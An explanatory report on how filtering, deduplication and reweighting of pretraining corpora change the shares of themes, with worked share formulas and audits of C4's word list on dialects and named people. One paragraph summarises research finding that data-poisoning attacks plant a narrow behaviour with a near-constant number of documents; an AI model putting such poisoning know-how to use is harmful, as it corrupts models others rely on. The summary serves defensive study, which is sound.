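# How filtering and reweighting pretraining data can amplify unwanted themes

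## What do filtering and reweighting do to training data, and what counts as an amplified theme?

Developers train language models on very large collections of text, most of it copied from the public web. They almost always alter the collection by filtering it, which means discarding documents they do not want, and by reweighting it, which means training the model on more of some kinds of document and less of others. Developers of image generators do the same with captioned pictures. Either operation changes how common each subject, group and point of view is in the training data, including subjects the developers were not thinking about when they wrote the filter.

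### From frequency to probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The text it learns from is called a corpus. During pretraining, the first stage of training, software runs passages from the corpus through the model and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the probabilities come to resemble the frequencies in the corpus. If "convicted" follows "the defendant was" four times as often as "acquitted" does, and nothing earlier in the passage favours either word, the model will give "convicted" about four times the probability.

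In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining statistically, as producing an approximation to the probability distribution of the training text. They also explain why training pushes the model towards a match: if simply scaling some of its probabilities up or down would reduce its prediction error, training has not yet converged. The match stays rough because a perfect one would take an impractical amount of data.

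How much a theme's frequency in the corpus affects the output also depends on the context. The number of medical pages has little effect on what a model writes after ten lines of computer code, but more on what it writes after "She went to see the". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats corpus frequencies as a prior, a starting expectation that evidence in the user's prompt has to outweigh. In that framework, a model can produce a common association even when the prompt points to a rarer one.

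Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into something like an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual methods as further training on chosen examples and rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that base training took about 47 days for the larger of the Allen Institute for AI's two Olmo 3 models, and post-training took about nine. Post-training can still change a model a great deal. Kalai and colleagues note that base models tend to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, while post-trained models may depart from this. So a tilt in a base model may not carry over to the assistant that people use.

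Before training starts, the developer fixes a token budget, the total number of tokens the model will train on. Filtering does not normally lower this budget, so when a filter discards some text, the model trains on more of the text that remains. Ettinger and colleagues had a cleaned pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and a budget of about six trillion, and they allowed the best-rated web text to appear up to seven times. Researchers also fix the budget when they compare filters. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained all their test models on the same number of tokens, whichever version of the data each model used.

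### The pipeline, step by step

Web text passes through a series of steps before a model trains on it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly the order used below, though real pipelines vary it. Most steps score each document, then apply a rule, usually a cut-off, that turns the score into a decision. Often, one person designs the score and someone else picks the cut-off years later.

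Most public corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the crawler works outwards from a list of addresses that volunteers first supplied in 2008, and that crawls of this kind favour wikis, news sites and blogs and lean heavily towards English. So even the unfiltered data, the baseline for judging what filtering changes, is a selective sample of the internet. Software then extracts the prose from each page and drops the menus and advertisements.

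Many pipelines also discard whole websites at this early stage, because checking an address takes much less computation than processing a page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million sites and a score for suspect words in the address. Such blocklists often combine public lists, so the people who classified a site as pornographic or spam may have known nothing about the model.

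The next step is language detection. A small classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping it. Penedo and colleagues required 0.65, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which builds a corpus from the pages they rejected, gives the share that passed as about 40%. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a lower cut-off of 0.5, while C4, an older corpus from Google, used 0.99 with a different classifier. According to Albalak and colleagues, the choice depends partly on how much text the developer needs, and a lower cut-off also keeps more writing in dialects that the classifier recognises poorly.

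Rule-based cleaning relies on counting. Typical rules drop pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, or pages in which a single repeated line makes up over 30% of the text. Developers mostly inherit these thresholds. Penedo and colleagues took a set of rules from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, and kept the original thresholds. Albalak and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of the many rules in use. They also point out that a rule that works for one kind of text can be harmful for another. Files whose lines are all the same length are often poor computer code, for example, but removing such files from ordinary writing would probably discard poems. Very little of this filtering concerns subject matter, but it removes a large amount of text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8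 billion left after applying a site blocklist, an English check and rules of this kind.

Removing duplicates reduced the total further, to 9.7 billion. This step affects whether text that is popular on the web also appears more often in the training data. If 500 sites reprint a news agency's story, the corpus can contain it 500 times or once. Developers choose how similar two documents must be to count as copies (Penedo and colleagues aimed at 75% similarity) and how widely to search for them. Searching across all 96 of their snapshots left about four trillion tokens. Searching within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion, and they preferred that version because test models trained on it scored better on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also meant that a page that stayed online for ten years could appear once for every snapshot that captured it, giving it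 more chances to be repeated than a page that vanished after a month.

A quality filter keeps text that resembles chosen examples of good text, so those examples determine what counts as good. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted as examples for the classifier that selected GPT-3's web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used instruction-and-answer data, plain-language explanations from a question forum, and conversations with chatbots. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a subset of their corpus, by having a language model rate pages for educational value and training a classifier on the ratings. Ziems and colleagues observe that the choice of examples reflects the values of the people who choose them.

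The cut-off then determines how closely the whole corpus must match the filter's criteria. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that, of about 15 trillion tokens, FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion with a minimum score of 3 and 5.4 trillion with a minimum of 2. Some developers deliberately filter less strictly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping some middling and lower-quality web text to preserve "long-tail diversity", meaning the many subjects that each appear only rarely.

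Harm filters remove text that someone has judged toxic, sexual, hateful or dangerous. The crudest are word lists. The original C4, for example, dropped any page containing any entry on a public list of obscene words. Classifiers are more discriminating, and the best known is the Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw trained it on online forum comments that annotators had marked as profane, insulting or threatening (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). It scores a text from 0 to 1, and its documentation recommends a cut-off anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. For most other filtering steps, a developer can try several settings and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Those scores are a poor guide to the cut-off for toxic text, because *DataComp-LM* (2024) classes its removal, like that of personal and copyrighted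 text, as serving purposes other than performance.

The last step is to set the domain weights. A domain is a part of the corpus defined by its source, topic or format, and its weight is the share of training tokens that the developer draws from it. The Pile, a public corpus, is about 24% web text, 9% Wikipedia and 4% computer code. Developers used to set these weights mostly by judgement, favouring books and encyclopedias. Ettinger and colleagues instead searched for them. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them all, and fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted average, within limits on how often any domain could repeat. The weights this kind of search produces depend on which tests are used.

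Filtering and reweighting are the same operation. Albalak and colleagues describe both as choosing how many times each document appears in the final dataset. Filtering includes a document once or not at all, while reweighting can also include it several times.

Outsiders can see how data was filtered and reweighted only for the few corpora whose makers publish their methods. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat curation as a trade secret. Longpre and colleagues found that developers who do list their procedures rarely explain why they chose them or what effect the procedures had.

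### Naming what to remove and naming what to keep

Longpre and colleagues distinguish two kinds of filter, which differ in how they treat text outside the category they target. A negatively-defined filter, such as C4's word list, removes the target category and keeps everything else on the assumption that it is usable. A positively-defined filter, such as a quality classifier, keeps the target category and removes everything else.

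The two kinds of filter differ in how they treat text their designers never considered. A word list would keep a forum about repairing tractors because it contains no obscene words, but a classifier trained on encyclopedia articles as examples of good writing may well score the forum low because it does not read like an encyclopedia. The accidental damage from a filter that specifies what to remove therefore tends to fall on pages that share vocabulary with the unwanted ones. A filter that specifies what to keep can shift the balance of the entire corpus, even when it works exactly as designed. Longpre and colleagues warn that in their work "toxic" and "quality" mean only that a document triggered a classifier, and that a human reader might disagree.

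### Amplified themes

Suppose a developer wants no sexual text in a corpus and drops every page that contains a word from a list. This removes the pornography, but it also removes a clinic's page about testing for chlamydia and a school nurse's guide to condoms, because they use some of the same words. The RefinedWeb paper raises this objection to word lists, which it says often remove legal and medical text. A newspaper column arguing about whether schools should teach contraception may contain none of the listed words, so it stays. Although the developer has added nothing to the corpus, political argument now makes up a larger share of the remaining pages that mention contraception, and medical advice a smaller one.

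In this report, a theme is any recurring subject, group, viewpoint or kind of portrayal whose frequency someone can count. Filtering or reweighting amplifies a theme when it increases the theme's share of the training text. That share can grow even if the number of documents containing the theme falls. If the filter deleted half of the newspaper columns but nine-tenths of the clinic pages, it might still have amplified the columns. Amplification also depends on which body of text the share is measured in. Political argument might become a larger share of pages on contraception while its share of the entire corpus barely changes.

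A claim that filtering amplified a theme is about the corpus. Researchers can settle it by counting how often the theme appears before and after filtering, if they still have the unfiltered text and can reliably recognise the theme.

Whether a model behaves differently as a result is a separate question. The obvious test is to train two models that differ only in the filter applied to their data, ask both about contraception, and compare the answers. The answers might be similar, because the surviving clinic pages could be enough to learn from or post-training could supply the missing advice.

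Counting alone cannot establish whether a difference did harm. That judgment requires a standard from outside the data, such as whether the advice is medically sound or whether the developer wanted the model to write this way. A developer who filters for quality, for example, may welcome more formal prose.

Many of the shifts in the following sections are unintended, which here means only that the curator neither set the change nor measured it. Computer code made up about 1.5% of the pool that Ettinger and colleagues assembled and 6.9% of the mixture they trained on. They chose the weights and published the result, so this large amplification was not unintended. The developer with the word list chose the words but did not choose the balance between columnists and clinics. If that developer had counted the text from both before and after filtering, and still used the filter, the shift would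 have been a known drawback.

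## How much does removing text raise the share of what remains?

When a filter removes a larger fraction of one category than of the others, the others make up a larger share of what remains. The size of the change depends on each category's share before filtering and its retention rate, the fraction of its text that the filter keeps.

### The share formula

Divide a corpus of T tokens into categories that do not overlap. A category with share pᵢ contains pᵢT tokens, and a filter with a retention rate of rᵢ for that category leaves pᵢrᵢT of them. Adding up what is left in every category gives the size of the filtered corpus. Dividing the category's remaining tokens by that total gives its new share, and T cancels:

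new share of category i = pᵢrᵢ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ)

The denominator is the average retention rate, with each category counted in proportion to its old share. It equals the fraction of the whole corpus that the filter keeps. Dividing the new share by the old one gives the amplification factor:

amplification factor of category i = rᵢ / average retention rate

A category gains share whenever it loses proportionally less text than the corpus as a whole. If a pipeline keeps 2% of a web crawl but 5% of its recipes, it deletes 95% of the recipes and multiplies their share of what remains by 2.5.

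The simplest filter removes all of one category and nothing else. If that category had a share q, the filter keeps 1 − q of the corpus, and every other share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q). Removing 1% of a corpus this way multiplies every other share by 1.01. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a blocklist for text about AI removed 9.3% of the corpus, which would multiply every other share by 1.10 if the blocklist removed only text about AI. This is called even amplification, because all the surviving categories grow by the same factor and their ratios to one another do not change.

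Real filters also remove text they were not meant to remove, and they remove more from some categories than from others. The table compares two filters applied to a hypothetical corpus that is 10% toxic text, 5% fiction, 35% news and 50% everything else. The first removes only the toxic text, while the second also removes 30% of the news, perhaps because crime and war reports share vocabulary with threats.

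| Category | Before | Toxic text removed cleanly | 30% of news removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fiction | 5% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| News | 35% | 38.9% | 30.8% |
| Other | 50% | 55.6% | 62.9% |

Fiction's share of the corpus becomes about 26% larger, although the filter removes no fiction. News loses 30% of its text, but its share falls by only 12% because the whole corpus shrinks too.

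Percentages like these are hard to interpret on their own, since a category's share can change because a different category changed. Ratios are easier to interpret because filtering multiplies the ratio of two categories by rᵢ/rⱼ, and nothing else in the corpus affects it. Before filtering, the corpus had seven tokens of news for every token of fiction. It still has seven after the clean removal, but only 4.9 after the uneven one.

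A category's retention rate cannot exceed 1, so its amplification factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the fraction of the corpus that the filter keeps. For example, a filter that removes a tenth of a corpus can raise a category's share by at most about 11%. But a filter that removes only 1% of a corpus can eliminate a small category completely.

### Shares within a subject

That ceiling applies separately to each part of the corpus, so a low ceiling overall still allows the balance within one subject to change a great deal. For example, a filter that removes 1% of all documents might remove 80% of those on that subject.

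Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents includes 100 about AI, 40 of them hostile to it and 60 neutral. A developer who wants less hostile text applies a filter that leaves ten of each. This could easily happen if the neutral documents mention the same disasters as the hostile ones to discuss how to prevent them. The filter cuts the number of hostile documents by three quarters but raises their share of writing about AI from 40% to 50%. If it removes nothing else, their share of the whole corpus falls from 0.4% to about 0.1%.

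This filter removed most of the hostile documents but raised their share of the remaining writing about AI. It helped if a model's output depends on the number of hostile documents in its training data. But if their share matters instead, the filter made hostile writing about AI more likely, and the developer would have done better not to use it.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) hypothesise that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to the fraction of training examples that support it, with each example weighted by how similar its context is to the prompt. Examples about other subjects therefore hardly count. Suppose an answer starts with probability P, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the similar examples that support it and a fraction b of the similar examples that do not. The new probability is Pa / (Pa + (1 − P)b),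 which is the share formula applied only to similar text. A filter that removes nine tenths of both kinds leaves the probability unchanged. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto offer this hypothesis as a possible explanation of their results and did not measure it directly.

Krestnikov (2026) studied a related question in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on math problems that came with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule and the two versions were equally common, the models gave the correct version 44% to 49% of the probability, depending on model size. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false version in 72% of test pairs. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90% of pairs.

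Random errors behaved differently from the consistent rule. With one random error for every correct solution, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. With four, the correct solution still got 36%, well above its 20% share of the data. A recurring viewpoint is probably more like the consistent rule than like random errors, though arithmetic is very different from attitudes to AI.

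Krestnikov's comparisons changed counts and shares together. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, separated the two by mixing invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts at a 30% share and about 80% of them at 40%. They attribute this to the limited capacity of a small model, which reduces its overall error more by using that capacity for the patterns of ordinary web text. The share needed for learning falls as models get larger, so a theme too rare to affect a small test model could still affect a large one.

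*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for one narrow planted behaviour, the effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the corpus, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This may be compatible with the evidence that a theme's share of the data matters. No other documents in the corpus showed a different way to continue the same kind of text, so the planted documents' share within that context stayed close to 100% however much other text there was. Hostile and neutral documents about AI, by contrast, do show different ways to continue similar text. A model might need a certain number of documents to learn a theme at all, and the balance among similar documents would then determine how often the theme appears in its output. None of these experiments tested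 that directly.

### Successive filters

A category's retention rate for a whole pipeline is the product of its rates at each step. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model for phones, reports these rates for a Common Crawl snapshot of 2.3 billion documents. The language filter kept 0.83% of the documents, line-level cleaning kept 83.26% of those, document-level rules kept 23.30% of what was left, and a filter on web addresses kept 98.86% of the remainder. Overall, the pipeline kept 0.16% of the snapshot, or about 3.7 million documents.

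Differences between categories multiply in the same way. Suppose each of five filters keeps 90% of news reports and 80% of personal blogs. The first filter raises the ratio of news to blogs by 12.5%, which a developer might reasonably ignore, but all five together raise it by 80%.

This only works if the developer measures each rate on the text left by the previous step. Mohri and colleagues ran three filters separately on the same sample of Common Crawl. An English detector kept 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetitive text kept 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" kept 50.4%. Multiplying those figures suggests that about 6% of the text would survive all three. Yet their reproduction of the RefinedWeb pipeline, which contains all three filters and several others, kept 13%. The filters overlap, so they often remove the same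 text. A page in Korean, for example, will usually fail both the English detector and the common-word rule, but a pipeline can remove it only once. Similarly, two filters that each remove many blogs may be removing the same ones, in which case their combined effect is smaller than multiplying their rates would suggest.

### The fixed token budget

Developers usually fix the token budget in advance, so filtering changes the amount of each kind of text a model trains on as well as the proportions. Suppose the invented corpus in the table holds a trillion tokens and the developer trains on a trillion. Without a filter, the model trains on 50 billion tokens of fiction. The uneven filter leaves only 795 billion tokens, so the developer repeats text to reach a trillion, and fiction supplies 63 billion of them, or 6.3%. News falls from 350 billion tokens to 308 billion, some of them repeats, since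 only 245 billion distinct tokens of news are left.

A developer with a larger crawl can replace the removed text by running more of the crawl through the same filter, which adds new documents in roughly the same proportions. Otherwise, the developer trains on the remaining text again. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with captioned images. If a filter cuts a pool of 128 million images to 12.8 million and the training budget is 128 million samples, the model trains on each remaining image ten times.

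Repeating the documents that survive filtering can cancel the reduction in how often a model trains on hostile text. In the earlier example of 100 documents about AI, if the developer also sets a domain weight that keeps writing about AI at its original volume, each of the 20 surviving documents appears five times. The model then trains on hostile documents 50 times, up from 40 before filtering.

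How often a source repeats also depends on the length of the run. A source with a billion tokens and a weight of 10% appears once in a trial of ten billion tokens and 100 times in a run of a trillion. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a reason small experiments fail to predict the best mixture for a large model.

### What repeated text is worth

The first few repetitions of a text are almost as useful to a model as new text, so repeating what survives a filter can strengthen the effect of its themes on the model. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They measured loss, a model's error in predicting text it was not trained on. Their largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over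 178 billion.

They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text. This multiple can never exceed about 16, however many passes a developer makes.

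Newer measurements show repeated text losing value faster. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated training with fresh data in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token on its second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average by the fourth or fifth pass; at 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. In separate runs on a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Some runs with many passes produced worse models than a single pass over the same text, which the 2023 formula cannot represent.

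The effect of repeating data also depends on the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that the performance of small mixture-of-experts models began to decline at four passes over the data, while that of conventional "dense" models did not decline until about eight. When they repeated only one domain within a mixture, performance declined mostly on that domain. A developer who repeats a small domain many times may therefore raise its share of training while making the model worse at predicting new text from that domain.

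All of these studies measure how well a model predicts unseen text, not how often it expresses a theme, and the two may not decline together. A document that a model has seen 20 times may add little to its general ability and still be easy for it to imitate.

### When unfiltered text does better

Strict filtering helps less as training gets longer, because the model repeats the remaining data more often. Goyal and colleagues showed this with models that learn to match images to captions. Keeping only the tenth of the pool whose captions fitted best raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points at a budget of 128 million samples. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each remaining image more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results. Muennighoff and colleagues had mixed results with text. Scores on language tasks improved when they kept the quarter of documents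 that were most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia and repeated them about twice, but not when they strictly removed overlapping documents and made four passes over the rest.

Mohri and colleagues asked whether enough computation would make filters for language models unnecessary. They drew random samples of 670 million to ten billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained dense models with 15 million to seven billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The strictest filter, the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, kept 2.1% of the text. They varied the model size and the number of training steps to find the lowest loss each dataset could produce with any amount of compute. The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text, so the raw crawl had no obvious advantage.

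With little computation, models did worst on the raw crawl. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that it would ever do better on raw text than on the four looser versions. Because the sample was small, its strictest version contained only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair. A further test used a strictly filtered version with 100 million tokens, and raw text still gave better results once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

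Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The researchers expected that version to catch up after more training. They suggest that shuffled text still carries some information, such as when "France" and "Paris" appear in the same jumbled sentence.

Larger samples needed much more training before the raw text came out ahead. A billion-parameter model did better on raw text than on RefinedWeb-filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but needed about ten passes over the ten-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that the crossover would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure it cites for the largest training runs. This estimate extends the trend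 far beyond samples of ten billion tokens. The paper predicts that filtering will remain useful whenever computation is the bottleneck.

Filtering gave better results in other experiments with ordinary budgets. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over a more loosely filtered dataset ten times larger, though they had to increase weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. This does not conflict with the result from Mohri and colleagues, who kept training on every dataset for as long as it seemed worthwhile instead of giving the larger one a single pass. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text was better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, but thought a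 moderately strict filter would probably be better than either. Mohri and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, domain weights or post-training.

Training on the raw crawl leaves every amplification factor at 1, so the model gets whatever balance of themes the crawler collected. The loss figures don't measure whether that balance is good. Mohri and colleagues checked part of it by having OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether pages in the crawl supported or contradicted the correct answers to exam questions. It found an average of 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting documents per question for astronomy, and 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics. Under their similarity model, filtering helps little when correct answers are already this dominant, and a very strict filter can do harm by deleting nearly all the relevant pages. They did not check viewpoints this way, since viewpoints have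 no answer key.

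## What else do filters for harmful text remove?

Developers rarely publish a corpus both with and without its harm filter. Google's C4 is an exception, and most of the evidence on what else these filters remove comes from it and from researchers who run published filters on new samples of Common Crawl.

### C4's word list

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of C4 that differ only in whether they were filtered with the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Both start from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and go through the same cleaning otherwise. The list's compilers meant it to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

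The list removed about 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, and one match is enough to remove a document.

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care, and some consisted of hate speech, which the list also targets. The researchers don't report how much of the remaining 69% was harmless.

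The researchers also searched for 22 word patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each predicted removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the strongest predictors. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

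Those percentages describe only the removed documents, so they do not show whether filtering raised or lowered the harmless share of the remaining documents that mention lesbians. If more than 22% of the documents mentioning lesbians were harmless before filtering, the word list raised that share, because the documents it removed were more often sexual or offensive than the ones it kept.

The audit's best-known result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to one of four varieties of English, then compared the varieties' removal rates. The table adds the shares before filtering and the amplification factors, calculated from their figures using the share formula.

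| Variety of English | Removed by the word list | Share before | Share after | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.12% | 0.09% | 0.73 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 1.00 |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.99 |

Filtering cut African American English's share of the corpus by more than a third. White-aligned English's share barely grew, because it already made up nearly the whole corpus, but the number of White-aligned documents for every African American English document rose from about 860 to about 1,400.

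Even without the word list, the model classified only 0.11% of C4 documents as African American English, so the list is not the main reason the dialect is rare there. C4's strict English detector may have removed some of it earlier, since such detectors tend to do worse on this dialect than on the English of white speakers.

### How reliable are the dialect labels?

The dialect model comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), in which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor inferred dialects from tweets and census data. They used 59 million location-tagged tweets posted by 2.8 million people in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the ethnic make-up of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged over each person's tweets to get the proportions of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places that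 person tweeted from.

The model learns how common each word is in each of the four categories. It initially assumes that people's vocabulary roughly matches the make-up of their neighbourhood, but adjusts this for individual messages whose words fit a different mix. It can then estimate how much of a new text belongs to each category.

The African American category matched what linguists already knew on several checks. For example, the spelling "iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely in that category as outside it. The Asian category, which is the "other" row in the table, worked badly and was partly a catch-all that included foreign words. Blodgett and colleagues were also unsure what the Hispanic category represented, so its 32% removal rate is less trustworthy than the 42% for the African American category.

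Even the African American category is only a rough guide. Many African Americans do not use the dialect, some other people do, and a neighbourhood's population is weak evidence about any one resident. The model was also trained on short, casual tweets, whereas C4 consists of web pages.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how well the labels work on such pages. Three native speakers of the dialect, which the paper calls African American Language, judged 1,054 documents that the model had placed in this category, most of them from C4. All three speakers had training in linguistics or computational linguistics. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or lists of performers such as Lil Wayne.

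The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of African American English and pages that merely share some of its vocabulary. The true rate for the dialect may be higher, because the speakers found genuine examples more often among documents the word list had removed than among those it had kept. Deas and colleagues also used the same model to recount the documents in both versions of C4. They found 447,032 in the version without the word list and 280,604 in the version with it, a removal rate of 37%, which is reasonably close to the original figure.

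### African American English in other corpora

Deas and colleagues applied the dialect model to 12 public corpora. RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text, had the highest share of African American English, at 0.18% of documents. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, had the lowest, at 0.0009%, or 200 times less. These corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to filtering.

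A second experiment held the source constant. Deas and colleagues took equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the model had confidently classified as African American English and as White-aligned English. They ran 16 automated filters on them, including English detectors, a toxicity classifier and many quality filters. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English documents lower average scores, so those filters were more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little of the dialect.

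Average scores are not enough to calculate how a filter changes each group's share of the data, because the number of documents it removes depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. If two groups of documents differ slightly in average score, a lenient cut-off might remove almost nothing from either, while a strict one might remove most of one and half of the other. The experiment also relies on labels with a probability of 80% or more, the range in which the native speakers most often disagreed with the model.

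To avoid depending on those labels, Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on conversation transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets known to contain African American English or to come from settings where it is common. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Filters of this kind would therefore tend to shift the remaining text in the dialect towards natural speech if the web contained many transcripts, but it contains few.

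The word list also changed which features of African American English appear in C4. The most common feature before filtering was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", but it was much rarer afterwards. Song lyrics became slightly less common. Before filtering, nearly 15% of the documents labelled as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with a hip-hop song, compared with 12% afterwards.

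The native speakers thought that 51% of the documents in the filtered corpus with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by another native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-made, and others were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect. There is no matching figure for the unfiltered corpus, so it is unclear whether the word list amplified such imitations.

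### Filters tested on named people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied how filters affect the people a corpus mentions. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such strategy. Very few developers had checked how their filters affected different groups. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open corpus, reports one such check, in which the developers tested their toxicity classifier on English from different countries.

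Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names and match them to Wikidata, a public database that lists many people's gender and birthplace. This produced an average of 128,025 mentions per sample, which they divided into four groups by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin. The post-colonial groups include some minorities born in Western countries, such as African Americans. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions.

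They then applied two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of each group's mentions that a filter removed. The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows women's share of the mentions that remained.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
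|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

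Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible in training data. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is very small. C4's word list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, but it removed so few mentions overall that women's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. With the Perspective API, the change is too small to appear in the table.

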